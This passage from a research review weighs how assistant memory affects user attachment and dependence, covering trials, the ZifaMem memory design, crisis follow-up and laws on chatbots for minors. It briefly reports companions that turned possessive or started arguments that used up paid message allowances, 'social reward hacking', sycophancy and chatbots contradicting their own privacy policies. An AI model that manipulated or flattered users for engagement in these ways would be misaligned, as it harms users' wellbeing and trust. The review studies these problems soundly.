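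Some people also showed signs of attachment. Four described PAIR as a friend, and one missed talking to it the day after the study ended. This doesn't amount to dependence, but two weeks is too short for much dependence to develop. By the end, people's opening descriptions were about a third shorter than at the start, which is harder to interpret because people's reasons differed. Some had learned what PAIR needed to know and left out the rest, while one shared less because the advice had become repetitive.

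### Who becomes attached, and who turns memory on

Studies of chatbot users often find that distress and heavy use go together. For instance, Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Zhang et al. (2026) that links AI companionship to smaller social networks. Using a companion may cause people to lose friends, but the same link would appear if people with few friends were more likely to want a companion.

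This kind of selection can produce a large difference between heavy and light users even if the chatbot does no harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely before they open the app, and using it doesn't change how lonely anyone is. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with one in ten of the others. That makes 180 heavy users, of whom 100 (56%) are lonely, and 820 light users, of whom 100 (12%) are lonely. A survey would find heavy users more than four times as likely to be lonely.

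Loneliness probably leads some people to use assistants. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed said they were isolated first and turned to an assistant because of it. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes at the end. A third factor can also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, someone who moves to a new country may lose their friends and their therapist in the same month, which would make them lonelier and give them more reason to talk to a chatbot.

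Even if lonely people are more likely to become heavy users, heavy use could still harm them. A lonely person might turn to an assistant for comfort and then put less effort into meeting people, which would deepen the loneliness and lead to more use. The results of a one-time survey would look much the same whether or not this was happening. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because if loneliness comes first and the assistant does no harm, limiting the assistant would take away some comfort without reducing the loneliness.

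People who choose to use memory may already differ from those who avoid it. The users who wrote memory files for their AI partners were already attached enough to go to the trouble. Several people in Vecchione and colleagues' study chose Claude for sensitive conversations because they understood that it wouldn't link one session to another. A company that compared customers who had memory on with those who had it off would therefore probably find more attachment in the first group, even if memory had no effect. Judging by the randomized trials, most of that difference could come from who chose to use memory.

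Logs and interviews mostly cover current users, which creates a further bias. A user who rehearses for a job interview for ten days, gets the job and never opens the app again is a success, but in the company's records they look the same as someone who quit because the assistant kept forgetting what they had told it.

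## The arguments for building alliance, limiting it, or building only part of it

Four positions cover most of the disagreement about an assistant's memory. The company could use memory to build alliance, limit memory to prevent attachment, use it for goals and tasks but not the bond, or let the decision depend on the setting or the user's choice. Each position depends on some claims that have more evidence than others.

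### Building alliance

The argument for building alliance has three premises: alliance helps patients in therapy and should help users too, continuity spares people from explaining themselves again, and many people have no other help. If all three are true, an assistant without memory fails the people who need help most.

According to Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, John Danaher defends the possibility of friendship with robots, and Sven Nyholm cautiously accepts human-robot relationships as genuine but asymmetric. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) objects that a friend must be a moral agent, with consciousness, intentions and accountability. But the case for alliance doesn't require friendship. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that the user's perception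 of a relationship gives it significance, whether or not the AI feels anything.

The premise about therapy is the weakest. Alliance probably helps patients somewhat, but the evidence that this carries over to software is thin. The bond has also predicted benefit less well than agreement on goals and tasks has.

The premise about continuity is easier to accept. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbot users, six participants wanted a complete record of their conversations for continuity and depth. But this is a better argument for memory than for alliance, because a stored fact saves users from repeating it even if they feel nothing for the assistant.

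There is also good reason to believe many people lack other help. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), in *A bridge, not a destination*, analyzed 7,949 comments on ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. Commenters valued AI where human care was missing or too expensive, but complained that it validated them too readily and worried that it would isolate people. YouTube commenters aren't a representative sample, but users of Replika (a companion app) and ChatGPT gave similar accounts in *Digital Companionship* (2025). They used chatbots when other people were unavailable or inconsistent, and all of them recognized needs that only people could meet.

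But having nowhere else to turn is also closely linked to dependence. Among the Dutch outpatients, the belief that nothing else could help was the best predictor of whether patients called themselves dependent on treatment. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) followed 100 patients through an eight-week day program for depression. In the main analysis, which adjusted for patients' initial depression, the belief that nothing else could help was the only one of three aspects of dependence clearly associated with worse depression during treatment.

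Patients may hold this belief because they are more ill, and someone who can't afford a therapist may be right. Still, the people with the strongest claim to an assistant's help may also be the most likely to become dependent on it. Their situation is a reason to help them, including by helping them find other people to turn to, but not to make the assistant as hard to leave as possible.

### Where the comparison with a therapist fails

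People who want to limit alliance point out that a therapist usually works under conditions that an assistant doesn't. Treatment is supposed to end, a supervisor may review the work, and the therapist has a professional duty to the patient.

The depression program had all of these. It lasted eight weeks, and therapists were supervised weekly. Between the second week and the last, patients' dependence on their therapist fell by 0.60 standard deviations. The need for contact, which includes dreading the end, fell least, by 0.33.

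Patients also became about equally dependent in two very different therapies. In one, therapists regularly shared with patients their own feelings about the patients' behavior. In the other, they kept more distance and concentrated on worry and rumination. This suggests that a closer relationship needn't create more dependence when it has a fixed end and proper supervision. But the groups were small (41 and 55 patients), and clinicians chose the therapy partly by diagnosis. The program also had no open-ended version for comparison, so dependence may have fallen because patients were recovering.

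An assistant has no such ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a Replika user who realized that the chatbot's existence relied on their interactions and worried about what would happen to it without them. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), most participants had no clear idea where their relationship with an AI was going, and they had few conventions or milestones to guide them.

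*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that a companion could become more independent over time or reach the end of its story. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, is a precedent. Neglected ones died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left. The paper concedes that endings hurt in human relationships too. Finishing a task is a less painful ending. The user with a job interview in ten days has a natural point to stop, provided that the assistant treats the goal as finished and doesn't look for another.

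### Duties and commercial incentives

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational assistants should have the same fiduciary duty as doctors, lawyers and investment advisers, who must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts of interest. An assistant without that duty could favor an advertiser over the user, who might never find out.

One objection is that a tool can't have duties, any more than a hammer can. Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the company, and that a hammer doesn't present itself as an adviser on every part of someone's life. Another objection is that the standard is unworkable. Erickson answers that law firms and medical offices meet it. That comparison is imperfect, because a doctor can examine a patient and ask a colleague for a second opinion, while a company would have to judge the interests of millions of people from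 what they type. The proposal doesn't require weak alliances, because if the missing duty is the problem, the company could accept the duty instead of limiting the alliance.

Lange thinks a problem would remain even then, because the company can rewrite the assistant at any time. Parents can set a nanny's hours and ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but they can't replace her personality overnight. Replika's maker did something close to that in February 2023, when it removed erotic roleplay. Users found their companions "cold" and "distant" and could complain to them, but the companions hadn't made the decision.

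According to Lange, a company does wrong if it leads people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship while keeping this power, even if it never releases a harmful update. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't remove the obligation, just as a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape responsibility by pointing to the small print.

Lange counts persistent memory among the features that create these expectations, along with a warm persona and gradual self-disclosure. For ordinary assistants, this claim is partly empirical, and the British trial gives it little support. Lange's argument applies most clearly to companions that profess devotion, but Lange extends a weaker version to general assistants whose makers do nothing even though they can foresee that users will treat the assistants as companions.

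Commercial incentives make critics more suspicious. Kirk and Gabriel call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's well-being. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that became possessive or started arguments. One user pointed out that arguing quickly used up the message allowance, after which users had to pay for more.

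That account shows how a company could profit from a quarrel, but not that anyone planned it. Incentives also depend on how a company charges. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains by keeping subscribers, but not necessarily by lengthening each conversation. These incentives are a good reason to distrust return visits as a measure of benefit, but they don't show how much memory contributes to attachment.

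### The path-dependence argument

Another argument for limits concerns people who never went looking for comfort from AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that small, unplanned uses can lead to lasting reliance:

1. Someone asks for help with a task, such as a tense email, and mentions how upset they are. The assistant responds supportively.
2. The support is better than they expected, so they think more highly of AI as a source of it.
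3. The next time they are upset, they are more likely to choose AI and less likely to choose a person.
4. AI is always available and people aren't, so returning to people begins to seem costly. Flattery, memory and designs that reward engagement strengthen the pull.
5. They put less into their relationships, get less practice at them, and may become isolated.

The paper calls this path dependence, because earlier choices make some later ones more likely and others harder. It concludes that regulators should cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, stop companies from tying such conversations to engagement targets, and require assistants to encourage users to talk to other people.

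There is decent evidence that people come to use assistants for emotional support without setting out to. Regular users describe this in interviews, and Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support.

Their main evidence for the change in preferences is the month-long ChatGPT trial, in which people told to discuss personal matters every day shifted toward AI support and away from human support. But these people were following the researchers' instructions and didn't start personal conversations by accident. The people assigned non-personal topics were closer to ordinary users with a task, and their preferences hardly changed. The open-ended group, which is the best test of the argument, also shifted toward AI, but its shift away from humans wasn't clearly larger than the non-personal group's.

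The later steps have less support. Path dependence implies that people struggle to turn back, but the trial didn't check whether preferences recovered once the daily conversations stopped. In a separate experiment, one short chat with a stranger made people less inclined to choose AI, so returning to people may not be difficult. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behavior, and the type of conversation had no detectable effect on how much people socialized.

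The proposed cap on memory is the weakest part of the argument. The ChatGPT trial didn't vary memory, and the trials that did found little effect on closeness or attachment. A cap could also do harm, because an assistant can't follow up on a conversation it has no record of. In the simulated crises described earlier, the assistant's most common failures were not following up and not helping plan next steps. The argument better supports changing how an assistant responds when someone confides in it, for example by having it ask whether a friend knows.

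### Using memory for goals and tasks but not the bond

A third approach would have the assistant remember the user's goals, what the user has tried and where the two of them disagreed, but not use those memories to seem close to the user. It relies on findings that agreement on goals and tasks tends to predict benefit better than the emotional bond does, and that relationship-seeking by the assistant increases attachment much more than memory does.

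Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, come close to this position. They say developers shouldn't deliberately create emotional dependence, for instance by having an assistant suggest that it missed the user. They propose as a model the professional norms of therapists, who are friendly but keep some emotional distance. Lange similarly thinks an assistant shouldn't say "I'll always be here for you" unless its maker is prepared to keep the promise.

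The obvious objection is that people experience being remembered as a form of care. *On Being Forgotten*, a paper by Ray, Gomillion and colleagues, treats memory as a signal of how much one person matters to another. *The Psychology of Being Forgotten* explains that this inference is reasonable because people better remember what they pay attention to. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it*, a single lapse usually has a small effect, but it hurts measurably even when the forgotten person makes excuses for it.

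A database stores the date of a user's interview as easily as their shoe size, so the stored date is no sign that anyone cares. But users may feel cared for anyway. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people with AI companions reported that larger memory limits deepened the relationship. They were already attached, so this doesn't show that memory would have the same effect on someone who uses an assistant for spreadsheets.

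How openly the assistant uses its memory probably matters too. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which a chatbot that explicitly mentioned past sessions was more engaging but raised more privacy concerns. Such mentions also make it hard to separate tasks from the bond. To help with the interview, the assistant has to ask whether yesterday's rehearsal went any better, which is also what a caring friend would ask. The Google DeepMind trial provides little evidence about this case because its assistant had instructions not to mention what it remembered.

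Complete separation is therefore unlikely, but partial separation may be enough. The assistant can ask about the rehearsal without claiming to have worried about it. This leaves out relationship-seeking, the behavior most clearly tied to attachment. Some bond will probably still grow out of the work, as it did for several students who used Woebot and Wysa, and there is little reason to prevent that.

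The survey of Dutch outpatients is somewhat reassuring about such a bond. Patients who felt closer to their therapist reported slightly more support from friends and family (a correlation of .15) and more hope and confidence (.18). Those with a greater need for contact reported slightly less of both (−.09 and −.19). However, patients who felt closer also tended to have a greater need for contact (.52).

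A more serious problem is that people can become dependent on an assistant just because it helps them with tasks. In the same survey, dependence was linked at least as strongly to agreement on goals and tasks as to the bond. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who decides not to join a program that would help them get around the city, because their assistant already does this well. If the company withdrew the assistant, this person would be stranded even if they felt no affection for it. Limiting the bond wouldn't help them. They would need a backup, and a commitment from the company not to withdraw the assistant without one.

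Limiting alliance could also make an assistant cold toward people in distress. In the sham acupuncture trial, patients got more relief from a warm practitioner than from a businesslike one, which gives this objection some support. In principle, it seems an assistant can be kind without claiming feelings or a personal history, but the British trial can't confirm this because its friendliness setting changed warmth, claimed feelings and flattery together. Some people might still find an honest, slightly reserved assistant less comforting when they are distressed.

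### Letting the setting decide

A clinical program can justify a closer alliance than a general assistant can. It can choose suitable patients, set an end date and have a professional review the conversations, as clinicians did in the Therabot trial. The results of such a program don't justify the same approach in an assistant that nobody supervises.

This works well for products with one clear purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant, which may act as both tutor and confidant. Manzini and colleagues point out that users blur these roles, which makes it hard to know which norms apply. The interview user could move from rehearsing answers to describing a panic attack within a few messages of the same conversation.

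### Letting the user decide

People want different things from memory, which is a good reason to give them a choice. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, some participants wanted to remove conversations, while others wanted to keep everything. One wanted to block certain memories and restore them later, because a person's willingness to revisit the past changes with their emotional state.

The question is whether choosing memory amounts to valid consent to its effects. Manzini and colleagues use the standard from medical ethics, which requires that a person be able to decide, be free from others' control and have the relevant information. Accepting the terms of service on the first day doesn't meet this standard very well, because nobody can foresee everything a general assistant will become to its user.

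Consent is also difficult because using an assistant can change what a person wants. Suppose the interview user turns memory on to practice answers, and a year later prefers confiding in the assistant to seeing friends. They would have refused that outcome at the start, but now they are content with it. It isn't obvious which preference should count, and asking whether they are satisfied only captures the later one.

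*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares designing for immediate wants to giving a cigarette to someone who also wants to quit. The comparison fits people who regret how much they use an assistant, but the user in this example no longer wants to quit. A change in preferences isn't bad in itself, since therapy and friendship also change what people want. The important considerations seem to be how the change came about and whether the person would still endorse it if they understood that. Kirk and colleagues call for systems that help users recognize patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Consent therefore has to be renewed, and users need to know something about how their use has changed. Consent works better for privacy, where a user can look at a stored fact and decide whether to keep it.

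If consent isn't enough, someone has to set limits, and those limits may be called paternalistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen people's autonomy by building their confidence, although it considers AI companions a more ambiguous case. Manzini and colleagues propose only minimum requirements, because people can reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant is. Erickson gives the example of a user who wants tips on the best vape. A responsible adviser could give the tips and mention the risks, without acting as a moral authority.

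This objection is much stronger against some limits than others. A company that stops its assistant from saying it missed a user who never asked for affection takes away nothing the user wanted. But deleting the record of an emotional conversation that a user wants to keep overrides their choice, and so does refusing to play a romantic partner for an adult who asks for one. Limits that override a user's choice need to be justified by evidence of harm, and there is little evidence so far that memory on its own causes harm. The objection is weaker for children, who may not be able to give valid consent.

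## Choices in the design of memory

Arguments about alliance often cover several decisions at once. A developer decides what the system records, how long it keeps each record, when it retrieves the record and whether the assistant mentions it. A developer who worries about attachment can be strict about one of these decisions and permissive about another.

Suppose the user with a job interview in ten days tells the assistant on Monday that they dread it and plan to memorize their answers. The assistant recommends practicing from short prompts instead, and the user doesn't decide between the two. The table shows how three memory designs would handle this conversation: one that builds the whole alliance, including the bond, one that limits alliance, and one that remembers only goals.

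| Step | Alliance-building design | Alliance-limiting design | Goals-only design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, on Monday | Saves the date, the plan and how frightened the user was | Saves nothing unless the user asks | Saves the date, both ideas for practicing, and that the user hasn't decided |
| Keeping | Indefinitely | Until the chat closes, or for a day or two | Until the user confirms that the interview is over |
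| Retrieving | Whenever the memory seems important to the user | Only when the user asks | When the user returns to the interview |
| Replying, on Thursday | Recalls Monday's fear and asks how the user feels, then practices | Asks what the user wants help with | Asks how practice went and whether to try the prompts |
| Afterwards | Asks how it felt and keeps the story | Has no record | Asks whether the goal is finished, then deletes the note |

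### What to record

ZifaMem, a memory system for AI companions, is a clear example of the alliance-building approach. According to Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, a companion that forgets last week's grief breaks the experience that its users want. The system therefore summarizes each conversation and moves the summary into long-term memory under this rule:

keep the summary if importance ≥ 0.5, or if the conversation had an emotional peak

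Suppose the user panics during Tuesday's rehearsal and gets nothing done, then on Wednesday calmly finds a good way to explain the gaps in their résumé. ZifaMem would keep Tuesday's summary whatever its importance score, but would keep Wednesday's only if its score was at least 0.5.

The developers tested ZifaMem with four language models on 52 items drawn from real conversations between people and chatbots. Another model graded the replies for emotional intelligence from 1 to 5. Replies based on ZifaMem's notes scored on average 0.42 points (11.4%) higher than replies based on the full text of the earlier conversation.

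No users rated these replies, so the result doesn't show whether people felt better supported. It also doesn't show that saving emotional moments helped, because the developers never tested the system without its emotional labels. They compared ZifaMem with Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, on only one model. Mem0 scored 4.46 and ZifaMem scored 4.26, a difference that could be due to chance. Organized notes of almost any kind may have the same benefit.

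The model followed a user's stated preferences better when it was given the user's exact words than when it was given either system's notes. With a simple search that returned passages from the original conversation, it respected the user's preferred style of interaction 77% of the time, compared with 66% for ZifaMem and Mem0. Together with the earlier finding that notes covering both sides of a conversation reduce sycophancy, this supports saving goals, plans and corrections close to verbatim, along with any objection the assistant made. These experiments tested models, so it is an inference that people would work better with an assistant whose memory was designed this way.

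Summaries can also omit that something was made up. ZifaMem's notes made Gemini 10 percentage points worse at telling fiction from reality, although the other four models tested showed no clear change. Someone preparing for job interviews might practice hard questions by playing a candidate who was fired for theft, and would not want that in their profile. Fang and colleagues suggest labeling fictional statements in the notes, which seems easy and sensible, but they haven't tested it.

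The goals-only design also has a problem at this step, because feelings are sometimes part of the task. This user wants to practice interview questions because they freeze, and a note that left out everything emotional would omit that reason. A better rule would be to save a feeling only when it affects the plan ("freezes when the question is phrased unexpectedly"). Someone has to write that rule into the system's instructions, and the system will sometimes apply it wrongly.

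### How long to keep it

The memory trials described so far lasted a month at most and didn't compare retention periods, so any advice about how long to keep a memory is inference.

An alliance-building design keeps memories indefinitely because a shared past is part of what it offers. An alliance-limiting design might copy the "ephemeral mode" defined in a California bill, which permanently deletes conversations and personal input within 48 hours, according to a 2026 California State Assembly committee analysis. By Thursday, the assistant would have no trace of Monday's conversation. Losing the goal would matter little because the user could restate it in a sentence. But people rarely repeat someone else's objection to their own plan, so the disagreement about memorizing answers would probably be lost for good.

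The goals-only design keeps a memory only as long as the goal it relates to. The main argument for this design comes from human therapy, where a planned ending gives therapist and client a reason to prepare for the client to manage alone. The design also protects the user from outdated goals, which models often fail to detect. A background process like ChatGPT's could have the assistant ask whether the interview has happened and whether the user still wants the note.

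The drawback is that a user who applies for another job six months later has to start again. An archive that the assistant can't search until the user reopens it would avoid most of this. The archive should keep dates. With histories of roughly 80,000 words, the model did worse on questions about timing when given ZifaMem's summaries than when given the most recent part of the text, though the comparison involved few questions.

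### When to retrieve it

ZifaMem ranks its stored memories with this formula:

score = 0.35 × similarity to the new message + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

A memory's strength depends on its age, how often the system has retrieved it, its importance and its emotional content. Only about a third of the score depends on what the user has just asked.

Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the user asks about trains to the interview. A memory of Tuesday's panic has little relevance (0.2) but is strong (0.9) and important (0.9), so it scores 0.07 + 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.655. A note that the user likes to arrive early is very relevant (0.9) but weak (0.3) and minor (0.2), so it scores 0.315 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.475 and ranks below the panic. This ranking might suit a companion whose users want it to keep their troubles in mind, but it works poorly for a question about trains.

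The experiments on stored profiles support narrower retrieval, but a strict similarity filter also discarded nearly all the helpful memories. The alliance-limiting design avoids bad retrieval by waiting for the user to ask, but then the user has to remember what the assistant might know. The goals-only design searches a small set of notes about one project. This should produce fewer irrelevant results without a strict filter, but that is a guess based on how retrieval works.

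A ten-day project may not need an elaborate memory. In one of the ZifaMem tests, the whole history was about 11,000 words, and a model given the full text did at least as well as one given ZifaMem's notes. In other tests with short histories, Claude followed preferences better when given notes, but two other models did not. For the interview, a developer could reasonably keep all the rehearsals in one project and give the model the full text.

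### Whether to mention it

An assistant can use a memory openly or silently. Mentioning a fear the user shared on Monday is the most direct way to make them feel remembered, so a design meant to build alliance does this often. A developer who wants to limit the bond might have the assistant adjust its advice without saying why, as the assistant in the Google DeepMind trial did.

Silence has a serious drawback, however. If the assistant offers on Thursday to write a script because of something the user said on Monday, and doesn't explain this, the user can't tell it that they have since changed their mind. They may also mistake their own idea for the assistant's judgment.

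The goals-only design would therefore mention a memory only when it changes the advice. On Thursday, the assistant would tell the user that it had suggested prompts on Monday and ask which method they want to use. It wouldn't bring up the dread unless the dread affected the practice. This is an inference, because neither large trial of memory compared mentioning remembered facts with using the same facts silently.

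### What users can see and change

Companies already make some of these choices for their users. Claude, for example, does not store health information by default. Users who disagree with the result need to be able to find and change the stored text.

Users need a page that displays the stored notes, because the assistant's own description of them is less trustworthy. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a study in which companion chatbots routinely contradicted their own privacy policies. Deleting a conversation also has to remove everything derived from it. If the system has merged Monday's chat into a summary of the user, deleting only the chat leaves the summary in place.

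Memory systems should handle users' corrections more carefully than they usually do. Some users of PAIR, the emotional support agent, found that their corrections didn't last. A correction should permanently replace the faulty note, and the system shouldn't rebuild the old version from earlier chats. The evidence is only an observation, but this remedy takes so little effort that it hardly needs a trial.

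Export matters most in an alliance-building design, because its users have the most to lose if the company changes or closes the product. But export can't restore a companion's manner, as people found when they tried to move theirs to another service. The interview user could easily take a one-page list of goals, attempts and corrections to another assistant or a human coach. An alliance-limiting design has little to export, which helps privacy but is a drawback for anyone who wanted a record of their progress.

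### Tone as a separate control

None of these choices determines how warmly the assistant talks, so developers should set tone separately from memory, as should users who are given a choice.

The experimental evidence is also strongest for tone. In the British trial, relationship-seeking increased attachment much more than memory did, so a developer who wants to limit attachment should start by reducing relationship-seeking, not by deleting memories. A developer may be able to remove the claimed feelings and the flattery and keep the kindness, but this is an inference.

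ZifaMem's developers found some support for that inference when they gave the companion a simulated mood that changed with the conversation. When the model had memory notes, the mood made no measurable difference to any of five scores. When it had the full conversation instead, the mood improved some of Claude's scores but lowered Gemini's score for emotional intelligence by 0.35 points out of 5. Even in a product built for companionship, a simulated mood seems to add little once the software remembers the user, at least according to the scores, which were assigned by a model.

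Company statements on tone vary. JCOTS quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but not one that users come to see as more than it is. OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging. Google has safeguards that stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion with users under 18. These safeguards restrict how the assistant presents itself, so they could work alongside any of the three memory designs.

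One of the commission's options for adults is a default version with limited sycophancy and no humanlike features such as emulated empathy. Users could choose other versions through an account. Experiments provide good support for limiting sycophancy. Removing all expressions of empathy is harder to justify, given how much a warm practitioner helped patients in the sham acupuncture trial.

### Remembering a crisis

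Suppose the interview user writes late on Tuesday that they see no point in going on if they don't get this job. On Wednesday they open a new chat and ask for help with a question about teamwork.

The alliance-limiting design has no record of Tuesday's message, and neither does a strict goals-only design, since despair isn't a goal. An assistant with either design might cheerfully give harsh feedback on a weak answer, or fail to recognize a vague remark about Friday as a warning. This is the strongest case against deleting all emotional disclosures.

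Storing the disclosure isn't enough, because assistants with memory often failed to follow up in simulations by Min and colleagues. How an assistant responds at the time may matter more, since no memory system would repair a wrong response. JCOTS describes a test of 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent emergencies, in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time. Another study examined chat logs from 19 people who reported serious psychological harm, and found that chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of the cases where users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The researchers selected those people because things had gone badly, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary users.

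The goals-only design can handle a crisis if it treats safety as a goal. On Tuesday the assistant would respond to the risk, direct the user to people who can help, and work out next steps with them. It would then save a short note of what the user said, whom they agreed to contact, and when to ask again. The user could see the note, which would expire after a set period unless the risk came up again.

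This is inference, and the note has drawbacks. It is among the most sensitive things a company could hold about someone. If it lasts too long, the assistant may treat a person who had one bad night as fragile for months. Some people will also say less if they know the assistant keeps such notes. These problems are good reasons to keep the note short and temporary, but they seem less serious than the assistant forgetting the bad night by morning.

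### Minors and the law

Teenagers mostly use the same assistants as adults. In a survey that JCOTS cites, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, the companion service. Companies have responded mainly by restricting what young users can do. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 from their usage patterns and gives them a restricted version. Parents can also link their accounts to their children's. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in 2025.

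The commission lists long-term memory under "hyper-personalization", a feature it associates with manipulation and with chatbots displacing other people. It acknowledges that little causal evidence connects design features to such harms across the population. One of its options for minors' accounts is to keep no data between chats by default and let parents loosen the setting. The case for this is precautionary. The large trials of memory studied adults, so they can't show that memory is as harmless for a 13-year-old, and adolescents may be more susceptible to manipulative design. But a default of no memory would erase a teenager's study plan and any record of a crisis.

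Few laws deal with memory directly. American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July. Most of the proposals require notices that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for crises and extra protection for minors. Virginia's two bills went to the commission for study instead of becoming law. One of them would have required companies to detect emotional dependence and reduce its risks, which would be difficult without comparing a user's behavior over time. A rule against dependence can therefore require a company to keep more information about its users.

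California regulates companion chatbots mostly through procedures. Under SB 243 (California Legislature), a company must publish its protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A newer law, SB 1119, adds annual assessments of risks to children and independent audits, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of online safety bills that also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

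China's rules cover AI that simulates human personality and communication in continuous emotional interactions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They took effect on July 15, 2026, and a commentary from Fudan University, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules presumably wouldn't cover an assistant that only tracked interview practice, but they might cover one that became the user's confidant.

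New York has gone furthest in regulating memory. Its existing law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Companions must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). Since the definition requires all three features, a company could apparently avoid this requirement by switching memory off, even if its chatbot still regularly talked with users about their most painful experiences.

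A second New York law, signed on October 28, 2026, restricts memory itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1. The law prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot features for minors, including the use of information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

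The same restrictions apply to any user whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who declines an age check gets the version for children. The definition of a covered chatbot is broad and probably includes general assistants. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that the memory clause limits the use of information but not its storage, and that the law never defines a session.

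For a 17-year-old preparing for a first job interview, the clause would rule out the alliance-building design, because the assistant couldn't use on Thursday the dread the teenager described on Monday. It might rule out the goals-only design too, since an interview is arguably a personal matter. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. The clause has no exception for safety, so the same problem would arise if a user had disclosed a suicidal thought the night before.

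The law's other bans, on flattery, claims of human emotion and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user, have better support, because these are close to the behaviors that increased attachment or distorted judgment in experiments with adults. These bans may still be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. A memory clause with exceptions for safety information and for goals the user has asked the assistant to track would give up much less than the current one. California's SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, according to Brinsa, so a company that kept a short safety note about a 17-year-old could argue that the note was reasonable.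 The company would have no obvious way to argue this under New York's text.

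## How to test an assistant with memory for alliance and dependence

New York's legislature restricted memory and ZifaMem's developers built a product around it, both without evidence from a randomized memory trial that ran longer than about a month. A company or university could run a longer trial, but it would need better measures than the satisfaction ratings, return visits and, sometimes, total alliance scores that most companies already have.

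### Why the usual measures fall short

Suppose two people use the same assistant to prepare for a job interview. One practices for ten days, gets the job and stops. The other also gets the job, but keeps rehearsing every night for five more months and no longer calls the sister who used to help. Both would probably give the assistant five stars, and counting return visits would make the second person look like the bigger success.

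A total alliance score wouldn't separate alliance from dependence. A user who rates the assistant 4 for goals, 4 for tasks and 3 for the bond has the same average (3.67) as one who rates it 3, 3 and 5, although the first mainly values the plan and the second mainly likes the assistant. Reporting the three scores separately would show this difference, but dependence can accompany high scores on all three, so researchers also need measures taken outside the chat and after it ends.

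### Six measures

| What to measure | Scale or test | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal agreement, task agreement and bond, scored separately | Short revised WAI, with four statements for each part | People barely distinguish goals from tasks, and the bond statements assume a helper capable of respect |
| Progress on the user's own goals | Goal Attainment Scaling, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better) | People can set themselves easy goals |
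| Distress when access ends | The 18-item dependence questionnaire by Geurtzen and colleagues, reworded for an assistant | It was written for patients, so the new wording needs its own validation |
| Human contact | Lubben Social Network Scale, six-question version | It was designed for older adults and changes slowly |
| Acceptance of bad advice | Weight of advice, a standard measure in decision research | It works only for numerical estimates |
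| Wellbeing | WHO-5, five statements about the past two weeks | Many things besides the assistant affect it |

In Goal Attainment Scaling, the user and a researcher write down at the start what each level of progress would look like. For someone who freezes in interviews, 0 might mean answering three of five unfamiliar questions without freezing, and +2 might mean answering all five. A rater who doesn't know which assistant the person used should check that the levels are realistic, then score a mock interview that the person does without the assistant, which also shows whether they can manage alone.

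Weight of advice measures how far someone moves toward a suggestion:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

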